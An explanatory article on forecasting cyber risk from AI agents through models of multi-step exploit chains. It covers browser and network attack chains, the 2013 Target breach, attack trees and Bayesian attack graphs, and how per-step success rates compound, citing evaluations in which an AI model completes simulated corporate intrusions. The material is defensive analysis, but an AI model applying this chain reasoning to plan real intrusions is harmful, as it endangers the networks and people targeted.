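# Modeling multi-step exploit chains to forecast cyber risk from AI agents

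## What an exploit chain is and why forecasters model it

An exploit chain is a series of vulnerabilities that an attacker uses one after another, each giving the access needed for the next. Attackers need chains because browsers, phones and company networks have several barriers protecting anything worth stealing, and a single flaw usually gets an attacker past only one of them. An AI system that can do only part of an attack therefore poses a different risk from one that can do all of it. People who forecast cyber risk from AI model chains to try to estimate how far a system is from completing a whole attack.

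### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use against a system. NIST, the US standards agency, counts weak security procedures and internal controls as well as faulty code in its glossary entry *vulnerability*. An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability.

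*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly zero-day review, defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public or patched. N-days stay useful to attackers because a patch protects only the machines whose owners have installed it, and Charrier and colleagues see a shrinking gap between the disclosure of an n-day and its use by several separate groups. The hard part of using a zero-day is finding a flaw that the vendor has missed, so a forecaster has to estimate how likely an attacker is to do that. For an n-day, the main uncertainty is often whether the target has patched.

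### Chains inside one device

Browsers show most clearly why one vulnerability is rarely enough. In 2008 most of them still kept the user's files and the code from web pages in one protection domain, so an attacker who could run code in the browser could also steal files or install malware. Adam Barth, Collin Jackson, Charles Reis and the Google Chrome team proposed splitting the browser in two in a paper that year. Its abstract appears in *Process Model and Site Isolation*, a design document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The rendering engine, which has to handle whatever a web page sends it, runs with few privileges inside a sandbox, a restricted environment for running a program. A separate browser process deals with the operating system. If an attacker takes over the sandboxed program, the sandbox helps to keep the attacker's code from damaging the system or reading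 the user's files (Chromium, 2008).

Google's engineers have since added site isolation for all desktop users of Chrome, as Reis, Alexander Moshchuk and Nasko Oskov described in 2019. Site isolation locks each rendering process to the pages of one site, which makes it much harder for a malicious page to get at data from another site. Chrome on Android isolates only some sites, chiefly those where people log in, and none on devices with less than about 2 GB of memory.

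The kernel lies beyond the sandbox. It is the core of the operating system and controls memory and hardware for every other program, so an attacker who controls the kernel controls more or less the whole device. GitHub's *One day short of a full chain* (2021) defines a "full" exploit chain in the usual way, as several vulnerabilities combined to give the attacker a privileged position on the target system. GitHub's researchers worked on three boundaries in an Android phone: Chrome's renderer, Chrome's sandbox and the kernel.

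Charrier and colleagues report a chain that real attackers used on Android devices. It went from Chrome's renderer to the separate graphics process, then through the graphics chip's driver into the kernel. If any of the three vulnerabilities had been missing, the attackers would have been stuck partway, perhaps with control of a renderer that can access very little, or with a kernel flaw they couldn't reach.

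The number of vulnerabilities needed to attack a phone varies. Charrier and colleagues found several chains in 2025 with three or more links, and they think better defences have forced some attackers to add links. Other attackers needed only one vulnerability because they wanted only what they could get from one application. Forecasters therefore have to specify the device and the attacker's goal before estimating the odds of success.

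### Chains across a network

Administrators also create boundaries within an organisation's network by dividing it into segments, which CISA (2022), the US cybersecurity agency, describes as subnetworks that provide additional security and control. Segments matter because an attacker's first access, or foothold, is usually an ordinary laptop or login rather than the machine that holds the valuable data. The attacker then moves from machine to machine, which is called lateral movement. The US National Security Agency's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) describes lateral movement as one of the most common techniques intruders use once inside a network. CISA (2025) promotes microsegmentation, which isolates smaller groups of resources, to limit it.

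The 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target is fairly well documented. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by Senate Commerce Committee staff, reconstructs it from press reports and expert analyses. The attackers first stole login details from a refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's systems for billing. They used these to enter the edge of Target's network, then moved into the inner network and onto the payment terminals in the shops, and finally sent the data out to the internet through Target's own servers. They reportedly got in on November 12, and data began to leave on December 2. They took some 40 million card accounts and up to 70 million other customer records. The committee staff could not establish how the attackers got from the contractor's access to the terminals.

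As far as the public record shows, much of that chain needed no software flaw. Someone with a valid password can log in without one. So it helps to reserve "link" for a vulnerability in an exploit chain and to use "step" for any action that must succeed for an attack to continue, whether or not it uses a vulnerability. A whole exploit chain on one laptop may be a single step in an attack on the company that owns the laptop. A forecaster who confuses links with steps can easily count the same difficulty twice.

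Target's security software raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed programs to send the data out, but the security team did not react. The same attackers, with the same tools, might have failed against a team that responded. The chance that a step succeeds therefore depends on the defenders as well as the attackers.

### Two vocabularies for steps

Before anyone can put a probability on a step, they have to decide what the steps are. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divided an intrusion into seven phases. They worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin and took the idea from US military doctrine, where a "kill chain" runs from finding a target to assessing the effects of striking it. It is a chain because a failure anywhere interrupts the whole process. Their version became known as the Cyber Kill Chain, and the committee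 staff used it to organise the Target case:

| Phase | What the attacker does | Target, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | May have found details of Target's vendors through web searches |
| Weaponization | Packs an exploit and a remote-access program into something deliverable | Probably prepared an infected email attachment |
| Delivery | Gets the package to the victim | Emailed it to the contractor |
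| Exploitation | Triggers the code | Recorded card data on the payment terminals |
| Installation | Establishes a lasting presence | Kept access and moved deeper, by an unclear route |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for remote control | Kept a connection from outside, by an unknown method |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the intrusion was for | Sent the data to outside servers over two weeks |

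The kill chain fits this attack only loosely. The committee staff combined two intrusions, one at the contractor and one at Target, into a single sequence. Lateral movement also has no phase of its own. Hutchins and colleagues mention it under actions on objectives, while the staff discussed it under installation. Two careful analysts could therefore count different numbers of steps in the same attack, which matters when forecasters multiply the probabilities of the steps.

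Hutchins and colleagues drew the optimistic conclusion from their model that one mitigation is enough to break the chain, since the attacker has to get through every phase. They gave the example of three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a zero-day exploit they had no protection against. The attackers returned in March with the same exploit and a new means of delivery, which got past the December defences, but another mitigation stopped them. By June the defenders had protection at several phases.

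The argument assumes that attackers must reuse their tools and infrastructure for an intrusion to be worth the cost. It also covers only one attempt by one route, so an attacker who can cheaply try again is in a better position than the model suggests. AI could weaken the assumption about reuse. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that the primary cyber risk from advanced AI is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to take a lot of time or expertise.

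MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, built a finer vocabulary called ATT&CK. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines a tactic as the reason for an action, such as persistence (keeping access to a system). A technique is how the attacker goes about it, and a procedure is the specific way a known group has done so. Lateral movement is a separate tactic. The paper places ATT&CK at a middle level of detail. It describes the Kill Chain as useful for the broad course of an attack but too coarse to show how one action relates to another or which defence applies to it. It treats exploit databases as too fine-grained, because they list individual flaws with little indication of when an attacker would use them.

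ATT&CK is more useful for naming the techniques in an exploit chain than for supplying numbers for a forecast. MITRE first published it in 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. For organisations' networks, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics in the October 2026 version. Some of the change is relabelling. In April 2026, for example, MITRE split the defense evasion tactic in two. The entries also come largely from publicly reported incidents, and Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. The number of groups recorded as using a technique is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers try it, and it doesn't show how often they fail.

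### What forecasters want to know

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools and acts on the results without step-by-step instruction. It can run a command, read the output and choose the next command itself, so it can attempt a whole exploit chain, whereas a chatbot can explain a step but needs a person to carry it out.

Forecasters have three questions about such attempts:

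- How likely is the agent to complete the whole chain?
- How does that likelihood change as models improve?
- Which link, or which step in a network attack, would defenders do best to break?

The answer to the opening question is the end-to-end success rate, which depends on the per-step success rates. A per-step success rate is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded.

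Most test scores measure how well an agent handles isolated challenges rather than a whole chain. In a typical capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to retrieve hidden text from a single target with a planted weakness. The test's designers have already chosen the target and given the agent access to it. In a real attack, the agent has to decide which machine to attack next, reach it, and keep track of what it learned many steps earlier. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) separates single challenges from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, because only the ranges test whether an agent can combine the steps of an attack.

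The gap can be large. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave both kinds of test to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges and completed a simulated 32-step corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Using 73% as the chance of completing the attack would have given a forecast that was much too high, while using it as the success rate for each of the 32 steps would have given about one in 24,000, which is far too low. Most steps in the simulated network were presumably easier than an expert-level challenge, but a forecaster couldn't have learned that from the challenge score.

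A rising score on single tasks also doesn't show how fast the end-to-end success rate will rise. If a model improves at a step it already completes nearly every time, the end-to-end rate barely changes, but the same improvement at the step where it usually gets stuck could raise that rate substantially. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed 6 of 10 attempts. Each version had only ten attempts, so luck could explain much of the difference, though one would expect the newer version to do better.

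The score is even less informative for defenders. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a model's success at a reverse-engineering challenge gives an organisation no particular reason to buy one kind of protection over another. In their own tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken, solved 11 of 50 challenges, but this result didn't show which phase of an attack now required fewer resources. They proposed using records of past breaches and expert estimates to find bottlenecks, the phases that require the most resources from attackers. They also thought that testers had paid too much attention to exploitation and too little to reconnaissance, evasion and persistence, where models showed significant potential.

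Even a true bottleneck may be the wrong place to spend money if the attacker can go around it. The usual tool for finding other routes is an attack graph, which models the states an attacker can reach and the steps that lead from one to another.

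## Attack graphs and how their probabilities are computed

Attack graphs show how an attacker could combine separate weaknesses. A modeller who assigns a probability to each step can calculate the probability that the whole attack succeeds. These methods date back to the late 1990s. Software now does most of the drawing and arithmetic, but good probabilities are still hard to obtain.

### Attack trees

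*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches below. The modeller draws the tree, gives each leaf a value, such as "possible" or a cost, and then works up from the leaves with a simple calculation to find the value for the goal.

The calculation depends on two kinds of node. At an OR node, the attacker needs only one of the branches below. For example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting through the door or learning the combination. At an AND node, the attacker needs every branch. To overhear the combination, for instance, the thief has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers aloud. The attacker's cost at an OR node is therefore the cost of the cheapest branch, and at an AND node it is the sum of the costs of all the branches.

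In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay so that the bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, the cost of threatening the person instead. Blocking one route raises the attacker's cost by at most the difference in cost between that route and the next cheapest.

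Schneier listed the probability of success among the values that a tree could include. But a tree contains only the attacks that the people drawing it think of. Schneier suggested passing the tree to someone else for additions, perhaps repeatedly over several months, and accepted that the analyst might still have forgotten an attack.

### The first network attack graphs

Trees get awkward in a network, where an attacker can hop from one machine to two others and come back to the original with more rights than before. Swiler and Phillips (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, proposed building a graph from the layout of the actual network. Their system, designed at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, takes three inputs:

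- attack templates, which describe generic steps and the conditions each one needs
- a configuration file, which lists the machines, their software and their connections
- an attacker profile, which sets out the assumed attacker's skills and tools.

The program matches the templates to the network to produce a graph. Each node is a stage of the attack, such as having an ordinary user's rights on a certain machine, and each edge is an action that moves the attacker to another stage. Each edge has a cost or a probability of success.

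The main output is the path most likely to succeed. Standard route-finding algorithms look for the path with the smallest sum, but a path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, provided the steps are independent. Swiler and Phillips therefore replaced each probability *p* with −log *p*. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the path with the smallest sum has the highest probability. They expected the probabilities to be rough, so they recommended examining all the paths whose probability is close to that of the best one. An edge that many of these paths share is probably a weak point.

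A forecaster who counts only the path most likely to succeed will underestimate the odds of an attacker who has several routes. Swiler and Phillips had also not yet generated a graph of realistic size.

### Automatic generation

Sheyner and colleagues automated the work in 2002 with a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can enter a forbidden state. Their paper appears in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). The user describes the machines and connections, the attacker's starting rights, the available attack steps and what the intrusion detection system can detect. The user also states a security property, for example that no attacker controls the database machine without setting off an alarm. An ordinary model checker returns one sequence of steps that violates the property. Sheyner and colleagues' modified version returns all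 such sequences and leaves out states from which the attacker can no longer reach the goal.

Sheyner and colleagues then treated the graph as a Markov decision process, a model of choices whose results are uncertain. They gave the goal a value of 1 and all other states 0, and used an algorithm to find the attacker's best choice in each state. The value it computes for the starting state is the probability that an attacker who always makes the best choice will succeed. With arbitrarily chosen detection rates, the attacker had a 0.2 probability of reaching the goal undetected. Adding a monitor on the traffic between the two internal machines cut this to 0.025, while adding one on the target machine cut it only to 0.16.

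The method became much slower as networks grew. The small example had 101 reachable states and took about 5 seconds. After the researchers added two machines, four kinds of attack step and several vulnerabilities, it had 6,190 reachable states and took 2 hours. Each node in the graph represents the state of the entire network, so each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of possible states. The graph also has a separate path for each order in which two unrelated steps can occur.

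*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) avoided most of this growth by working with single facts instead of whole-network states. It takes in reports from vulnerability scanners, machine and firewall settings, user accounts and a policy on who may access which data. It combines them with general rules of the form "if these facts hold, the attacker gains this access". The program applies the rules until they yield nothing new, then lists each access that breaks the policy and the steps that lead to it. Excluding the scans, the analysis took about 16 seconds for a simulated network of 2,000 machines.

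MulVAL also proved useful on a real network with about 700 users. The workstations had four known vulnerabilities, but only one let an outsider reach users' files. The other three required an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. They therefore patched only the vulnerability that outsiders could use, which avoided a reboot.

A year later, *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) extended MulVAL to produce the full graph. It has Schneier's two kinds of node. A fact is an OR node, since the attacker may have several ways to make it true, and each use of a rule is an AND node, since all of its conditions must hold. The size of the graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines. For comparison, Ou and his colleagues ran Sheyner's tool on ten machines with five vulnerabilities each, and it produced a graph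 with 10 million edges.

### Bayesian attack graphs

MulVAL's basic output is whether an attacker can gain some access. To get a probability, researchers convert the logical graph into a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each node depends on the nodes that lead into it. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard version. The inputs are the graph and, for each vulnerability, the probability *p* that an attacker who meets the precondition can exploit it. The output is the probability that the attacker reaches each node.

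The formulas for a node with *n* preconditions are:

- **AND:** *P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ if the attacker has met all the preconditions, and 0 otherwise.
- **OR:** *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ), counting only the preconditions that the attacker has met, and 0 if there are none.

The OR formula is 1 minus the chance that every available way fails. Both formulas assume that the exploits succeed or fail independently.

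Computing probabilities across a large graph is hard because many nodes share ancestors. A table of every combination of outcomes for 40 nodes would take up 8,192 gigabytes. The exact methods that Muñoz-González and colleagues tested avoid building that table and can handle graphs with hundreds of nodes. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) used an approximate method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and reported acceptable accuracy on artificial graphs with thousands of nodes.

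### An invented example

Suppose an attacker can enter a network by route A, which works with probability 0.4, or by route B, which works with probability 0.3. Once inside, the attacker must complete step C (0.5) and then step D (0.8). Entry is an OR node:

1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58

The attacker needs entry and C and D, so the probability of the whole attack is:

0.58 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.232

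This assumes that the attacker tries both routes, once each, and that failure on one doesn't affect the other. Retries would raise the figure. Other assumptions about the same four numbers give different answers:

| Assumption | Calculation | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker tries only the better route | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Both routes, independent | 0.58 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.232 |
| Both routes, but B works only where A also works | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
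| Both routes, but never both open at once | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.28 |

The paths A–C–D and B–C–D both go through C and D, so if C fails, both paths fail. Combining their probabilities, 0.16 and 0.12, with the OR formula treats them as independent and gives 0.261, which is too high. A Bayesian network avoids this error because it includes C only once.

Defenders can also update the network with evidence during an attack. If they discover that someone has got in, the probability that the whole attack succeeds rises from 0.232 to 0.4. The probability that route A worked rises from 0.4 to about 0.69, and the probability for route B from 0.3 to about 0.52, so investigators might check A first.

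### Where the probabilities come from

For real vulnerabilities, modellers often start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. They may divide the score by ten and use the result as the probability that an exploit succeeds. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that CVSS estimates the impact of a vulnerability rather than the chance of exploiting it, and that researchers use it because they lack a better indicator. They prefer the exploitability part of the score, which is meant to measure how difficult the exploit is.

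The overall score is a poor substitute because it mixes difficulty with damage. If two flaws are equally easy to exploit, but one gives the attacker full control and the other reveals a single file, the first gets a higher score, so after division by ten it also looks more likely to work. Even the exploitability part is a rating of difficulty, and there is no reason to expect attackers to succeed in 80% of their attempts on vulnerabilities rated 8. Errors compound along a chain, so changing the probability of each of three steps from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the chain's probability from 0.73 to 0.34.

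The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone, somewhere, will be seen exploiting a published vulnerability in the next 30 days. That probability depends heavily on how many attackers care about the product. A flaw in rarely used software could have a very low EPSS score even if exploiting it works every time against the one company that runs the software. EPSS is therefore better suited to estimating whether attackers will try a vulnerability than whether a given attempt will succeed. It also has no scores for unreported zero-days.

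Swiler and Phillips suggested estimating the probabilities from expert polls, incident statistics and experiments. In one example, they used their own estimate of 0.9 for the chance that a person would open and run an email attachment. Experiments come closest to providing the probabilities used in the formulas, because they count successes among a known number of attempts. Repeated trials of an AI agent also produce a success rate, but it applies only to the targets and defences tested.

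An analyst also has to write down what each attack step requires and what it gives the attacker. Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, cite an estimate that this can take from ten minutes to several hours per step. They suggest filling the gaps with worst-case assumptions and checking by hand only the few vulnerabilities that turn out to matter. This saves a lot of work, but a forecaster who forgets to replace the worst-case values will overestimate the risk.

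The standard Bayesian model also treats all attackers as equally skilled and keeps the success probabilities fixed over time. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2015) think changes over days or weeks are slow enough to handle by recomputing the model. Differences in skill matter a lot in forecasts about AI, so the older design with an attacker profile seems more suitable. A forecaster could keep the network fixed, change the profile from a novice to an AI agent, and compare the results.

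### Loops, shared causes and size

Attack steps often form loops. An attacker who controls a machine can change its files, and an attacker who can change its files may be able to take control of it. Each ability seems to follow from the other, even if the attacker has no way to gain either. Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so the modeller has to remove them. Ou, Boyer and McQueen showed that a standard search for edges that close loops may delete a real attack path, depending on the order in which it visits the nodes. They described a test for edges that add nothing, but left its implementation for future work.

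The usual simplification is monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses access once gained. Going around a loop then gains the attacker nothing, and the order of unrelated steps no longer matters. This is largely why MulVAL scales so well. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* objects that models with this assumption can't represent real-world situations. Defenders sometimes notice intruders and lock them out, as Target's security team might have done if it had reacted to the alerts in 2013. Ou, Boyer and McQueen reply that nearly every attack has its root cause in how someone configured the network, so a model can omit the low-level details and still show why the attack is possible. That seems a fair defence for an administrator looking for weaknesses, but the assumption is more of a problem for a forecaster, because a model in which defenders never remove anyone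 will tend to overstate the attacker's chances in a well-monitored network.

Shared causes can distort a forecast even more. If an attacker can compromise each of ten laptops with probability 0.1, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of compromising at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. But if the laptops are identical and the only uncertainty is whether the exploit works on that model, it works on all of them or none, and the chance is 0.1. The attack graph is the same in both cases. Swiler and Phillips noticed a similar problem with attacks that need two users' accounts, since an attacker who can get one can often get the other. They proposed treating the two compromises as a single event.

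Merging nodes in this way also keeps the graph small. When Lippmann and Ingols reviewed the field in March 2005, shortly before MulVAL, no system had analysed a network of more than 20 machines. They thought large organisations needed graphs covering 10,000 to 100,000 machines, and recommended grouping those with the same vulnerabilities and connections. Ou and colleagues noted that a network of 12,000 machines might contain only a dozen kinds, though they had not worked out exactly when such grouping is safe. If one laptop in a group has missed its updates, the grouped graph will omit the attacker's easiest way in.

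### Zero-days and human steps

An attack graph can't include a vulnerability the modeller doesn't know about. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2015) leave out zero-days, social engineering (tricking people into helping) and insiders, and describe such assumptions as common in the literature. Omitting an alternative route makes the estimate too low, while omitting a step the attacker has to complete makes it too high. In the invented example, including a forgotten phone scam that gets the attacker in with probability 0.5 would raise the probability of entry from 0.58 to 0.79 and that of the whole attack from 0.232 to 0.316.

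Modellers can add human steps to an attack graph. MulVAL lets them mark people as likely to fall for a trick, and they can include a stolen password as a step like any other. But it is hard to know which human steps to include. The attack on Target began with an email to a refrigeration contractor, a step that a graph built from scans of Target's own computers would probably have missed.

One approach to zero-days, called k-zero-day safety, is to count them rather than estimate their probability. Here *k* is the smallest number of different unknown vulnerabilities that an attacker would need to reach a given asset. If an attacker needs one in the web server and another in the file server, *k* is 2. A higher *k* means a safer network, and the modeller doesn't need to know anything about the flaws.

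Ou and colleagues ran a similar test with MulVAL. They assumed a hypothetical flaw in one piece of software, or in two at once, and checked whether an attacker could then violate the security policy. On a simulated network with 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of software, checking all the single flaws took 12 seconds and checking all the pairs took 273 seconds. Administrators can therefore find out in advance whether the policy would still hold after one or two new flaws are announced.

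The count *k* treats a flaw in a heavily defended browser and one in a neglected printer as equally hard to find. It also doesn't change when attackers get better at finding flaws. Suppose an attacker needs one zero-day in each of two particular programs and has a 10% chance of finding each, independently. The chance of finding both is 1%. If AI raised each chance to 50%, the chance of finding both would be 25%, but *k* would still be 2. Forecasters can use *k* to describe a network's structure, but they still need to estimate how easily attackers can find each flaw.

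### A test against human attackers

*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with the results of an exercise. Two teams of Swedish security specialists spent two days attacking the networks of eight fictitious organisations and gained full control of 40 of the 199 machines. MulVAL, using a vulnerability scan, had predicted that an attacker could take full control of 80 machines but not the other 119.

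| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Compromised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Full control impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The predictions were less accurate than guessing. The teams used only publicly known exploits, so zero-days can't explain the misses. In all 34 misses, the scanner had failed to report the vulnerability that the attackers used. Adding the missing vulnerabilities by hand fixed only 7 of the 34, because MulVAL also treated any exploit launched from another machine as giving the attacker only limited rights, when these exploits actually gave full control. With both errors corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 compromises.

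The 74 machines that MulVAL wrongly predicted would be compromised are harder to interpret. The teams chose their own targets and had only two days, so some of those machines might have been compromised later. The networks were also more vulnerable than a typical company's, and the simulated users clicked on every link they received. Sommestad and Sandström urge caution and call for more tests. But MulVAL found almost 500,000 attack paths in these networks and still missed most of the actual compromises. Better probabilities on those paths would not have fixed this, because the missing paths were not in the graph.

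## How success rates combine over many steps

The end-to-end success rate of an attack is the product of its per-step success rates:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The probability that an agent completes an exploit chain is the product of the success rates of its steps, where each rate is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however much the steps depend on each other, because the conditional rates account for that dependence.

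Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the chain rule in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to estimate how often an attack completes every phase. They lack measurements of the conditional rates, so they assume values and ignore correlation between stages. Forecasters who multiply success rates from separate tests make much the same simplification, and their estimates can be far too low or far too high.

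### Small gains on each step

If all *n* steps are equally hard and the success rate *p* stays the same throughout, the product is *p*ⁿ. These are illustrations with invented rates:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 52% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 72% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

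If an agent's success rate per step improves from 0.90 to 0.99, it goes from almost always failing a 32-step task to succeeding nearly three times in four. A single error ends the attempt, and at 0.90 the agent would make about three errors in 32 steps. At 0.99 it would make about one error in every three attempts.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how many steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*:

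*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For *s* = 0.5, a per-step success rate of 0.99 gives about 69 steps and 0.999 gives about 693. To go from 8 steps to 16, 32 and then 64, an agent has to raise its per-step rate from 0.917 to 0.958, 0.979 and 0.989. Each doubling takes about half the improvement of the one before, so someone who watched only the single-step score would think progress was slowing down. Sinha and colleagues derived this relationship by assuming that the success rate is constant and that errors are not corrected, but their experiments showed that the rate is often not constant.

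Steps in a real chain also differ in difficulty. Suppose 31 steps each succeed with probability 0.99 and one succeeds with probability 0.5. The whole chain then succeeds 37% of the time. Making the 31 easy steps perfect would raise this only to 50%, while raising the hard step to 0.99 would bring it to 72%.

### Shared causes

Suppose an agent faces two kinds of target in equal numbers. On the easy ones it completes every step, and on the hard ones it completes each step with probability 0.8. The average is 0.9 per step, which would imply a 35% chance of completing ten steps. The actual figure in this invented case is 55%:

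0.5 × 1.0¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.5 + 0.054 = 0.554

The chain rule still holds, but the conditional success rates are not all 0.9. An agent that has completed nine steps is probably working on an easy target, so its chance of completing the tenth is about 0.98. The rate rises along the chain even though the agent learns nothing and no step gets easier.

Anything that affects many steps at once, such as poor security across a whole company or an agent's familiarity with the software it finds there, can make an agent that succeeds at one step more likely to succeed at others. Multiplying the average success rates then underestimates the probability of completing the whole chain. It overestimates that probability if success at one step makes later steps harder, for example because every action gives the defenders another chance to notice the intruder.

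Shared causes also reduce what an attacker gains by retrying the same target after a failure. In the example, every failure happens on a hard target, so a second attempt on that target succeeds only 11% of the time, while an attempt on a new target still succeeds 55% of the time.

### The half-life model

Since analysts may divide the same attack into different numbers of steps, they can instead measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research non-profit, did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI takes, which is usually much shorter.

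Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of the METR results: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far, the hazard. If the hazard is a constant λ, the probability of completing a task of length *t* is e^(−λ*t*), which is the curve of radioactive decay. The 50% time horizon *T*₅₀ is then the agent's half-life, and the formula becomes

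*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would complete a four-hour task 25% of the time and an eight-hour task 6% of the time.

To find the 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀) = 0.8

*t* = *T*₅₀ × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × *T*₅₀

So the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. A rough check is that three tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, all succeed with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693. (Ord's paper gives 1/70 for both of the last two, evidently a misprint.)

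In this model, dividing the work differently doesn't change the chance of success. An hour-long task has the same chance of success as six ten-minute tasks in a row. Analysts who disagree about the number of steps in an attack would still get the same answer if they agreed on how long the whole attack would take a person.

Ord used METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. Judged by eye, Ord's curves for six agents fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Ord called for a formal comparison. The best agent at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is about 0.25, compared with the model's prediction of 0.32, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

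People's success rates did not fall as a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Alternatively, the data might combine people of different ability, which has the same effect as combining easy and hard targets.

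### Tests of the constant hazard

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard is constant by using a Weibull curve, a standard survival curve with an extra parameter, κ, for how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord, who concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably have no constant half-life.

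METR uses a third curve, the logistic curve, in which success at length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)^β). The slope β sets how quickly success falls, and the 80% horizon is (1/4)^(1/β) times the 50% horizon. With a slope of 1 it is a quarter, about the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The three curves agree at the 50% horizon but not far from it, as this illustration shows:

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 1 |
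|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The data do not clearly favor either curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic curve for seven others. Yet the 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long under the Weibull fits as under the logistic fits, according to Ord, who regards horizons at that level as deeply uncertain. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

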